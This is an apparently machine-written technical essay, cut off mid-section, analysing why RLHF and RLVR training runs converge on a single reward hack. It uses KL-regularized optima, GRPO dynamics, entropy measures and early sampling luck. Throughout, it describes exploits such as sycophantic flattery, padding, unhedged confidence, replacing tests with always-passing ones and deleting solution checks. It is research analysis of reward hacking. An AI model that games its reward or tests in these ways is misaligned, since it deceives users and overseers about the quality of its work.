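# Why RLHF runs settle into one reward model exploit: entropy collapse, early chance and lost exploration

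## What it means for a run to settle into one exploit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people like. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which one they would choose, and the language model then trains with that network's scores as its reward. The scores only approximate what people want, so the model tends to come across kinds of responses that earn a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure, and training makes it produce more of them. Researchers call each of these kinds an exploit, or a reward hack.

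Most rewards have more than one flaw of this sort, yet a single training run often ends up exploiting just one. The training objective may favour that exploit over the others, chance in the early steps may have led to it, or the policy may have stopped sampling alternatives. These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires careful definitions.

### How the training works

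The reward model is the network that scores responses. It learns from pairs in which a person preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability of that preference as $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each response gets a single score, even though accuracy, tone and length may all have influenced the person's choice. Developers often freeze the reward model before training the language model against it, which keeps its flaws the same for the whole run.

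The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. At each training step, the policy generates a batch of responses, called rollouts, by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model scores each rollout. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score to get the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout scored than expected. A policy-gradient update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

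Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts of the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards and a group of eight rollouts, a lone pass gets an advantage of about 2.5. If seven of the eight pass, each pass gets about 0.35, and if all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

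The loop scores only the responses the policy generates. A kind of response that doesn't appear in a batch gets no reward, and its probability can change only as a side effect of updates on other responses. With 256 rollouts per step, a kind of response that the policy generates 1% of the time appears in about 92% of steps, while one it generates 0.01% of the time appears in about 2.5% of steps.

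RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, known as the reference policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

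Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi$ the policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Some experiments set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty, so training can move the policy any distance from the reference if that raises the reward.

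Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps most of this loop but replaces the reward model with a program, such as a test suite for code or an answer checker for mathematics. The policy can still find exploits because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a checker that tests only the final result doesn't test how the policy got there. Other set-ups fall between the two and use a second language model to judge whether an answer matches a reference.

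Much of the relevant evidence comes from RLVR and from such judges, and it may not fully carry over to learned reward models. Ties between successful exploits are common when a checker gives either full marks or nothing, but exact ties should be rare with a reward model because its scores are graded. The objective itself may then have more influence on which exploit a run settles into.

### One reward with several flaws

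Suppose a reward model overrates length, flattery and a confident tone. All three flaws are plausible. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy, which means siding with the user even when the user is wrong. It found a statistically significant amount in all five, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each of a set of prompts with a bias written into them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, which rewards a policy for dropping its hedges. A preference for length is less clearly a flaw, because longer answers sometimes do contain more, and the same paper cites evidence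 that the link between length and reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens.

In a hypothetical run against this reward model, a user writes that he is about to put all his savings into one company's shares and asks for an opinion. A short, honest reply about the risk scores 1. A reply padded to four times that length scores 2, as does one that praises his courage or one that predicts the share price without a hedge. At the start, the policy writes each of these three bad replies about 3% of the time. Four hundred steps later, it praises the user in 97% of its replies, but it still writes at ordinary length and hedges about prices as usual. Padding would have scored just as high, and a reply that combined praise, padding and a firm prediction might have scored higher still.

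Real exploits aren't always this distinct. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a finding by Beigi and colleagues that a policy optimised to exploit only length or only sycophancy also increases the other. Whether a run has settled into "one" exploit therefore depends partly on how the researcher categorises the responses, and a researcher who uses broader categories will find more settling.

A real run with cleaner categories comes from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both a solution and the test that checks it, and it earns full reward if the one passes the other. Three hacks were open on every prompt:

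- replacing the test with one that always passes (2.0% of rollouts before reinforcement learning)
- deleting the check that the solution uses each number exactly once (1.6%)
- swapping the problem for an easier one (0.8%)

After plain GRPO the model used the always-passing test on the majority of its rollouts.

All three hacks earn the same reward when they work, but they may not work equally often. Making a test always pass will almost never fail, whereas a model that has deleted the check on the numbers must still reach the target. The winning hack was probably the most reliable as well as the most common at the start. Once it filled most of each group, the other hacks also had little advantage to gain, an effect Ward and colleagues call "preempting exploration". The end state fits all of these explanations, so it can't distinguish between them, which is a common problem with evidence from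 the end of a run.

### Lock-in and ordinary convergence

Lock-in means that a run stays with one exploit although another of equal or higher reward was available, because the policy no longer samples the alternative often enough to learn it. If the policy sampled several exploits and settled on one with a higher reward than the others, that is ordinary convergence, which is how reinforcement learning should work, even if the result is unwelcome. To establish lock-in, a researcher has to know how much reward the neglected exploit would have earned and how often the policy was still producing it, and a reward curve doesn't show either.

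In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report both outcomes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using GRPO, with another language model as the only judge and no KL penalty. Before one pair of runs, they used fine-tuning to plant two kinds of bad answer. One was a claim of authority, in which the model says it has analysed the problem with its advanced algorithms and that the answer is correct. The other was an empty explanation, which asserts that the answer follows from some theorems. The judge accepted the claim of authority on 61% of problems and the empty explanation on 90%. The policy initially gave the claim of authority about 2% of the time and the empty explanation about 0.5%.

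In both runs the claim of authority took hold first, by step 50 or 60. With one random seed, the empty explanation took hold 20 steps later and had replaced the claim of authority by the end of training at step 300. This is ordinary convergence, even though the run adopted the lower-reward exploit first. With the other seed, the policy had stopped producing the empty explanation, and the run kept the lower-reward exploit to the end. This outcome fits the definition of lock-in about as well as anything published so far. The run that got stuck had started with slightly more empty explanations (0.59% of responses against 0.39%), so the starting rate alone can't account for the difference. However, the seed also determined which examples went into the fine-tuning, so the two runs did not begin from identical models.

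Whether a run is locked in, in this sense, depends on its training budget. A language model gives almost every response some tiny probability, so a run ten times as long might have produced the empty explanation again.

A run can also go wrong without settling into any exploit. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, uses "reward hacking" only for cases where the learned reward rises while an outside judge's score falls, and "optimisation collapse" for cases where both fall. A policy that degenerates into low-scoring gibberish has collapsed in this sense rather than settled into an exploit.

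### Two kinds of entropy

Explanations that appeal to lost exploration usually rest on a fall in entropy, so it matters which entropy. The quantity in most training logs is token entropy, the policy's uncertainty about the next token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$H_t=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

The sum runs over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when the next token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The logged value is the average over positions and rollouts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Researchers call it entropy collapse when token entropy falls quickly towards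 zero while the reward could still improve.

Entropy over exploits is a different quantity, $-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of the policy's exploiting responses that use exploit $k$. It is zero if they all use the same exploit and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, if they are spread evenly over $K$ exploits.

Either token entropy or entropy over exploits can be high while the other is at or near zero. A policy that flatters on every prompt, but words its flattery differently each time, has high token entropy and zero entropy over exploits, so it looks healthy in a log of token entropy. Another policy might have memorised four texts of 500 tokens, one for each of four exploits, and pick among them evenly. If the texts differ from the first token on, all of the uncertainty is in the choice of that token. It comes to $\log 4\approx 1.39$ nats, or about 0.003 nats per token when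 averaged over the text. This policy would look collapsed in the log, although its entropy over the four exploits is at its maximum and all four keep turning up in the rollouts.

Both cases follow from the chain rule for entropy, under which the entropy of the whole response equals the entropy over exploits plus the average entropy of the wording within each exploit. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) similarly splits the entropy of correct mathematical solutions into a part for the solution strategy and a part for how the policy words a given strategy. The entropy over exploits is a tiny part of the total. If a policy goes from four equally common exploits to one, and its wording within each stays as varied as before, the average token entropy of a 500-token response falls by only 0.003 nats, which is too little to notice in a log. A large drop in token entropy is therefore mostly a drop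 in variety of wording, and it is evidence of lock-in only if variety of wording and variety of exploits tend to fall together.

Experiments on correct solutions suggest that a model's overall plans can stay diverse even when its next token is very predictable. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured the diversity of recurring strategic phrases in a model's reasoning and found that it rose steadily during training. *DyJR* (2026) points out that token-level entropy does not distinguish a different reasoning method from a different choice of words, and instead counts distinct methods among 32 responses per question. Both papers study legitimate strategies in RLVR, but counting exploits the same way would be straightforward wherever a researcher can label them.

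Settling into one exploit is closer to mode collapse, in which a policy's responses concentrate on one or a few kinds of output, than to entropy collapse. But a policy can collapse on each prompt and still use more than one exploit across all prompts. For example, it might always flatter the user on questions of opinion and always pad its answers to questions of fact.

### Three explanations and their predictions

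If the objective favours the exploit, a perfect optimiser with unlimited exploration would also settle into it, because it has the highest reward after subtracting any KL penalty. If early chance decided which exploit won, several exploits had about the same reward, and one happened to appear a few more times in the first batches. The updates made that exploit more common, which brought it more reward and increased its lead.

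The lost-exploration account covers what happens to the alternatives afterwards. *What Broke & Why* describes a loop in which reinforcement concentrates the distribution on whatever has scored best so far, entropy falls, and the policy explores less, which leaves reinforcement even less variety to work with. The policy can therefore stop sampling an exploit that would have earned more reward before it has sampled it enough to learn it.

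| Explanation | New random seeds | Hotter sampling in training | Restart from before the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective favours the exploit | Nearly every run ends in the same exploit | The same exploit wins, perhaps later | The same exploit comes back |
| Early chance picked it | Runs end in different exploits | Winners still vary between runs | Another exploit may win |
| Lost exploration removed the rest | Some runs miss an exploit that pays as well or better | Fewer runs miss it | The missed exploit gets another chance |

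Hotter sampling means raising the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so rare tokens come up more often.

The table makes these predictions look easier to tell apart than they are. If ten seeds all end in flattery, the objective may favour flattery, or the starting policy may have flattered ten times as often as it padded, giving flattery an early lead in every run. To separate these explanations, we can change the starting rates while keeping the reward fixed, but running more seeds won't help. Results from hotter sampling are also ambiguous, because it produces more nonsense along with more rare exploits, so a second exploit may exist even if the run doesn't find it.

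The explanations are also compatible. Chance can determine which exploit a run finds first, and lost exploration can then keep the run there, which is a plausible reading of the stuck run that Lyu and colleagues report. Early chance alone doesn't explain why a higher-reward exploit failed to displace the first one later.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Theory can identify the policy that would maximize the training objective. With a KL penalty, that policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times an exponential function of its reward. But this is little help in predicting where a real run of a few hundred steps will stop. Researchers have often measured entropy during training, but nearly always token entropy, which has the limits described above.

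Repeated runs are rarer because they are expensive. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) assembled 325 of them on programming problems, covering 33 training recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack, and found that it varied between runs of the same recipe. But each of their two environments contained a single loophole, and they labelled every rollout only as correct, hack or other. Their data can therefore show that chance affects when hacking starts, but not whether it affects which of several exploits a run settles into.

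In an intervention, researchers change one part of the training setup and observe the result. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injects known biases into a reward based on a list of grading criteria, then studies how easily a policy discovers each bias and how far the policy can exploit it. This gives better evidence about causes than observing an unaltered run, because the researchers know in advance which biases are present.

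Few studies record which of several available exploits a run settled on. Abahana classified 1,920 changes in individual responses between checkpoints of small RLHF models and found reward hacking in up to 14% of them, depending on the training settings, but didn't sort the hacking by exploit. Lyu and colleagues are the main exception. They tracked 14 kinds of bad answer across 36 main runs against seven judges, noted which one took hold first in the 12 runs where any did, and described exploitation as "winner-take-all within a run". However, they trained only one small policy, against judges of mathematical answers, and planted most of the exploits themselves because the untreated model almost never produced them.

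## When the training objective itself favours a single exploit

A researcher can use the reward, the reference policy and the penalty weight $\beta$ to calculate, without training a model, how a perfectly trained policy would divide its responses among exploits. If nearly all the responses would use the same exploit, the objective alone is enough to explain why a run settles into it.

### The optimum and the odds between two exploits

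For a given prompt, take the reference policy and reweight each response by an exponential function of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the standard objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

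The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy. The other term is a penalty for differing from $\pi^*$, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The objective therefore has exactly one optimum, $\pi^*$.

Dividing the optimal probability of one response by that of another cancels $Z$ and leaves the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\times\exp\left(\frac{r_B-r_A}{\beta}\right)$$

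The formula also applies to whole exploits if every response within an exploit gets the same score. If the scores vary, an exploit's highest-scoring responses count for more, especially when $\beta$ is small.

Suppose exploit A scores 5.0 and has a reference probability of 0.001, while exploit B scores 5.5 and has a reference probability of 0.0001. Every other response scores 1.

| $\beta$ | Odds of B to A | Share using A | Share using B | Other responses |
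|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 45% | 55% | about 0.0001% |
| 0.05 | 2,200 | 0.05% | 99.95% | practically none |

With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty prevents most of the hacking. At 0.2, almost every response is an exploit, but the two exploits are about equally common. At 0.05, the policy has settled into B. All three rows have the same reward flaws and starting policy. The two exploits are equally common when $\beta$ is $0.5/\ln 10$, or about 0.22.

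If A and B had equal rewards, the exponential would equal 1, so A would stay ten times as common as B at every $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ would make both more common relative to honest responses.

If two exploits start out equally common, a reward gap of about $7\beta$ (0.35 at $\beta=0.05$) is enough to put 99.9% of their combined probability on the higher-reward one. Gaps this large between exploits are probably common with learned reward models.

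### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the odds formula to argue that lost diversity often results from correct optimisation. In their example for unequal rewards, two equally probable responses differ in reward by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.001, a value they describe as common. After training, the better response is more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. When rewards are equal, as they often are with automatic checkers, training to the optimum never makes a rare response more probable relative to a common one.

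They checked the formula on a toy policy that chooses among 100 tokens. Two groups of tokens had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the 0.75 group had the higher reference probability. The formula put the tie at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and the optimised policy switched its preference to the higher-reward group between 0.15 and 0.10.

This account differs from a common explanation that attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reverse KL, the usual direction, as tending to encourage "mode seeking", because it penalises the policy only where the policy places probability. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from fitting models that are too simple for their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible enough policy can match both peaks, so they think the shape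 of the target matters more than the direction of the KL divergence.

Although language models are flexible, they may not be able to represent the ideal mixture of passing responses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network with this limitation, trained on pass-or-fail rewards. It predicts, though only qualitatively, that the policy collapses when $\beta$ is small, because even a slight edge in pass rate then outweighs closeness to the reference policy. For example, if responses A and B both pass and A starts ten times as common, dropping B altogether adds only about 0.1 nats of divergence. At $\beta=0.05$, a gain of half a percentage point in the pass rate is enough to offset that.

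The same reasoning applies to the three puzzle hacks that Ward and colleagues found. If all three always worked, and each hack's starting rate were the same on every puzzle, the optimum would keep them in their original proportions. The always-passing test would then make up about 45% of the hacks, but it actually reached a majority of all rollouts. The hacks are probably not equally reliable, though, and a lower success rate acts as a reward gap if the policy can't tell in advance which attempts will fail. At $\beta=0.05$, if two hacks start out equally common, the optimum would favour one that never fails over one that fails a third of the time by more than 700 to 1.

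#### The experiments and the fix

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted. Across several values of $\beta$ and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one answer, and most of these settled on 1, which the base model already preferred.

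This result only partly supports the theory. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's odds of 1 versus 2, so 2 should not have become rarer relative to 1. The few runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain, because they reversed the base model's preference for 1. Something about the training process must have pushed these runs away from the optimum.

Their proposed fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum spreads over all good responses. It takes a threshold for a good response and picks as its anchor $z$ the good response in the batch with the highest reference probability. Every other good response $y$ then gets the reward

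$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

The correction exactly cancels the difference in reference probability. In the example with $\beta=0.05$ and a threshold of 5, A is the anchor. B's reward drops from 5.5 to about 5.12, which makes A and B equally probable at the optimum. In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often.

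One of the paper's experiments used a learned reward model, which makes it closer to RLHF. It trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and counted functionally distinct answers. The base model averaged 4.01, compared with 3.96 after ordinary training with GRPO and 3.88 with RLOO, a similar algorithm. The two versions of MARA raised the average to 4.14 and 4.62. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the increase to 4.62 is a clear improvement. MARA also scored higher on a second reward model not used in training, but it didn't improve a measure of diversity in meaning. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct answers here, so a learned reward and a KL penalty don't always produce visible collapse. However, the experiment didn't count exploits, and a policy could give functionally distinct answers that all flatter the user.

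If MARA worked as intended against a flawed reward, it would make more exploits visible without making the policy any more honest. It gives equal probability to individual responses, so an exploit with many wordings would still get a larger share than one with few. It can also adjust rewards only for responses the policy has sampled.

### Expected return and inverse probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the reward term itself. They study a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and has one adjustable number for each. They assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so sampling noise plays no part. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, then

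$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Training weights each outcome's advantage by how common the outcome already is. Two outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, so training increases the more common one's lead.

Suppose responses A and B both get a reward of 1, all other responses get 0, and A and B start with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01%. Under this equation, the odds of A to B rise from 10:1 to about 270:1 by the time A accounts for half of all responses, and to about 2,700:1 by the time the zero-reward responses have fallen to 1%.

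Sinha and colleagues conclude that the expected-return objective causes collapse, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularization or optimisation algorithm. When rewards are unequal and there is no penalty, the objective does favour a single outcome, since putting all the probability on the best one maximizes expected reward. But their conclusion doesn't follow when A and B have equal rewards. Every division of the probability between them then earns the same expected reward, so the collapse comes from this particular update rule rather than the objective. The natural gradient, another standard rule, measures step size by how much the policy's distribution changes. Under that rule the log odds change at a rate of $r_i-r_j$, so two outcomes with equal rewards would keep their original odds. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum preserves the reference odds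 between equally rewarded outcomes.

Their equal-reward result is therefore better evidence that an early lead matters than that the objective favours one exploit. Their experiment on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations supports this reading. There were 35 paths to the first destination and 7 to the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, yet ended up at the first nearly 100% of the time. If the objective had rewarded randomness over whole paths, the optimal policy would have gone to the second about one time in six.

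Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Common outcomes then lose their extra weight, and for nonnegative rewards the policy converges to probabilities proportional to reward:

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

In GRPO, the method estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the group. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, seven through exploit A and one through exploit B. Plain GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. With the scaling, the B rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each A rollout gets about −0.4, so the update favours the rarer exploit. This works only if B appears in the group. If each rollout has a 0.01% chance of using B, it would appear in about one in 1,250 groups of eight.

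Sinha and colleagues tested the method by training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on three kinds of puzzle with complete lists of valid answers. The trained model could produce 44% of the valid answers instead of 16% on causal graphs, 90% instead of 32% on three-dimensional structures, and 61% instead of 10% on Boolean expressions. These gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. The 44% comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and a limit on the scaling, and with groups of four the figure was below 18%.

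Applying the method to reward-model exploits raises two further difficulties. First, someone has to define the outcomes, which means recognising the exploits well enough to sort responses by them. Second, a Bradley–Terry reward model determines only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither its predictions nor the KL-penalised optimum. But the method's outcome probabilities, which are proportional to reward, would become almost uniform, with honest and exploiting outcomes about equally common.

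### Nonzero probability for every exploit

A proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. Juneja and colleagues train a generator, which writes flawed reasoning steps, against a process reward model, which judges individual steps of a solution and is trained to catch the errors. The generator's objective includes a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which they say prevent mode collapse.

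Their proof starts from the same formula for the optimum. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, then $\pi^*(y)$ is also positive, because the exponential is always positive. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

The mathematics is correct, but nonzero probability is a very weak guarantee. In the example with $\beta=0.05$, exploit A keeps a positive probability while B accounts for 99.95% of responses. A language model that computes its token probabilities with a softmax gives every token some probability, with or without a penalty. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the best responses as the penalty weight approaches zero.

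Their own settings show how little diversity the guarantee requires. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for an objective with both a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta+\eta}\right)$$

The entropy bonus flattens the reference probabilities and weakens the effect of the reward. In the example with $\beta=0.05$, if each exploit is treated as a single response, adding a bonus of the same weight reduces the odds of B to A from 2,200 to about 47. B still has about 98% of their combined probability.

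Juneja and colleagues set both weights to 0.01. An error that fools the reward model earns the generator 1, and one that gets caught earns 0. If two errors are equally common at the start, but one fools the reward model 64% of the time and the other 50%, the odds between them at the optimum are $\exp(0.14/0.02)$, or about 1,100 to 1 in favour of the first. The first error then has 99.9% of their combined probability, leaving 0.1% for the second.

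That calculation assumes a fixed reward model, but in their training the reward model keeps learning. If it learns to detect the generator's most common error, the reward for that error falls and another error can replace it. This could keep the generator's output varied, but a frozen reward model in RLHF doesn't create that pressure.

### From the optimum to a real run

If the objective favours B, restarting training from the reference policy with the same reward and $\beta$ won't help, because the optimum is unchanged and a run that reaches it will return to B. Changing $\beta$ or correcting the reward could help. Once developers remove B's advantage, A may become the favoured exploit in the next run.

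At the optimum, B dominates because its extra reward justifies the penalty. This isn't lock-in, since even a policy that kept sampling A would have no reason to switch to it. The lower-reward exploit can also dominate without a failed search. At $\beta=1$, the optimum uses A more often than B because moving further towards B would add more penalty than reward. A researcher who compares only raw rewards could mistake that for a run that failed to find B, so a fair comparison under a KL penalty includes the penalty.

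The formula also assumes that the algorithm optimises the stated objective. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that this depends on how developers implement the KL penalty. RLHF has traditionally subtracted the penalty from the reward, which gives correct gradients on average with the simplest estimator. GRPO instead adds a different estimator to the loss. This estimator is correct on average, but its gradient is biased, so the run doesn't optimise the intended objective. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which changes the effective size of every reward gap.

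GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO may in effect use the opposite direction, forward KL, whose optimum has a different shape:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. Exploits with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. But with the rewards in the table and $\beta=1$, B's share would be about 78% under forward KL, compared with 0.9% under reverse KL. Readers can therefore infer little about how concentrated the optimum is from the value of $\beta$ in a training configuration unless they know the form of the penalty.

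Even with the right objective, a real run may stop far from that objective's optimum. Lyu and colleagues report a stuck run that kept the claim of authority even though the objective favoured the empty explanation.

The odds formula doesn't include the number of steps, batch size or learning rate, so it can't predict whether a run will find the better exploit in time. With 256 rollouts per step, A would at first appear in about one step in four and B in about one in forty, so the updates could make A common long before B had appeared often enough for its higher reward to reinforce it.

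## How chance early in training picks the exploit

If two exploits earn the same reward and are equally common at the start of training, the training objective favours neither, but a run can still end up using only one. Each training step uses a limited sample of rollouts, so one exploit can get ahead by luck. Policy-gradient training then enlarges that lead.

### Why a lead grows

Imagine a policy that chooses from a short table of responses, some of them exploits. Each response $i$ has a logit $\theta_i$, a raw score that the softmax function converts into a probability:

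$$p_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}$$

The policy's mean reward is $\bar r=\sum_k p_k r_k$. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ at a rate of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and reduces every other $p_k$ at a rate of $p_i p_k$. The effect on the mean reward is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial\theta_i}=p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i-\sum_{k\neq i}p_i p_k r_k=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Training moves each logit in proportion to this gradient. The term in brackets is the response's advantage, and the factor $p_i$ scales it by how often the policy gives that response.

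That factor can outweigh a large difference in reward. In the example from the previous section, exploit A scores 5.0 and starts at 0.1%, exploit B scores 5.5 and starts at 0.01%, and everything else scores 1. The mean reward is about 1.004, so the gradient is about 0.0040 for A's logit and 0.00045 for B's. A's logit rises about nine times as fast, although B has the higher reward. B would need a reward of about 41 for its logit to rise as fast as A's.

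If A and B had equal rewards, their advantages would always match, and A's logit would at first rise ten times as fast. The blog post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, proves that the ratio of A's probability to B's then keeps rising as long as some lower-reward response has any probability. The natural policy gradient doesn't have this feedback, because it moves each logit by the response's reward alone. With sampled updates, though, the log odds between two equally rewarded exploits stay the same only on average and can drift a long way in any one run.

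If B has the higher reward and there is no penalty, training with exact softmax gradients eventually converges to B. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper bound of $5/(c^2t)$ on the remaining shortfall in reward after $t$ steps, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $c$ is the best response's lowest probability at any point in training. With $c$ at 0.0001, the bound doesn't guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 until step 5 billion. Actual convergence may be far quicker than this worst case, but the bound doesn't guarantee it within a run of a few hundred steps.

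### How the first batches create a lead

Now suppose that A and B have equal rewards, each starts with a 0.1% chance of appearing in a rollout, and each step has 1,024 rollouts. On average, the policy uses each exploit about once in the first step. Exactly one of the two appears in that step in about 46% of runs, both appear in 41%, and neither appears in 13%. Their counts differ in about 70% of runs, since one can appear more often even when both appear. An exploit with a 0.01% chance per rollout appears in only about 10% of steps.

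A single appearance of an exploit can have a large effect in GRPO. In a group of 16 rollouts with one success, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}/16$. The success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If the success used A, the update makes A more likely to appear in the next batch. If B hasn't appeared in the batch, no rollout reinforces it.

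Luck matters less as the exploits become more common:

| Share of rollouts using each exploit | Expected count of each in 1,024 rollouts | Standard deviation of the gap between the counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 102 | 14 |

The typical gap is larger than the expected count at 0.1%, but only about a seventh of it at 10%. By then, the feedback mostly enlarges a lead that had already arisen by chance.

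The Geodesic post simulates this with three responses, two of which share the highest reward and start out equally likely. It uses RLOO, which is close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Runs from the same starting point ended with very different mixtures of the two responses. The differences were smaller with larger batches and a lower learning rate, because the sampled updates then stay closer to the exact gradient.

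Luck can also decide the result for a while when rewards are unequal. In another of the post's simulations, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because some fail, while a hack always earns 1. If the hack starts out rare enough, a run with exact updates learns the honest solution first and switches to the hack only after many more steps. With sampled updates, some runs from the same starting point happen to try the hack early and learn it right away. A developer who saw one honest run could easily conclude that the reward was safe.

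An exploit that appears late must earn a higher reward than the established one to spread, because a group in which every rollout scores the same provides no learning signal in GRPO. Suppose fifteen rollouts in a group use exploit A and one uses exploit B. If every A scores 5.0 and B scores 5.5, B gets the maximum advantage, 3.9. B's advantage would be the same if the gap were only 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In practice, a learned reward model would give the A responses varying scores, which would shrink B's advantage. Even so, GRPO promotes a better exploit quite well once the policy samples it.

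### When a lead becomes permanent

Mei and colleagues asked whether sampled updates can leave a policy permanently stuck. In their basic setting, the policy picks one action per step from a table, observes its exact reward and updates. The sampled natural gradient update divides the reward by the chosen action's probability and adds the result to that action's logit. Dividing by the probability keeps the update correct on average.

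Since a probability is at most 1, each time the policy picks an action with reward $r$, that action's logit rises by at least $\eta r$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the policy happens to keep picking a worse action, the probability of picking anything else shrinks exponentially. These probabilities have a finite sum, so there is a positive chance that the policy never picks the better action again.

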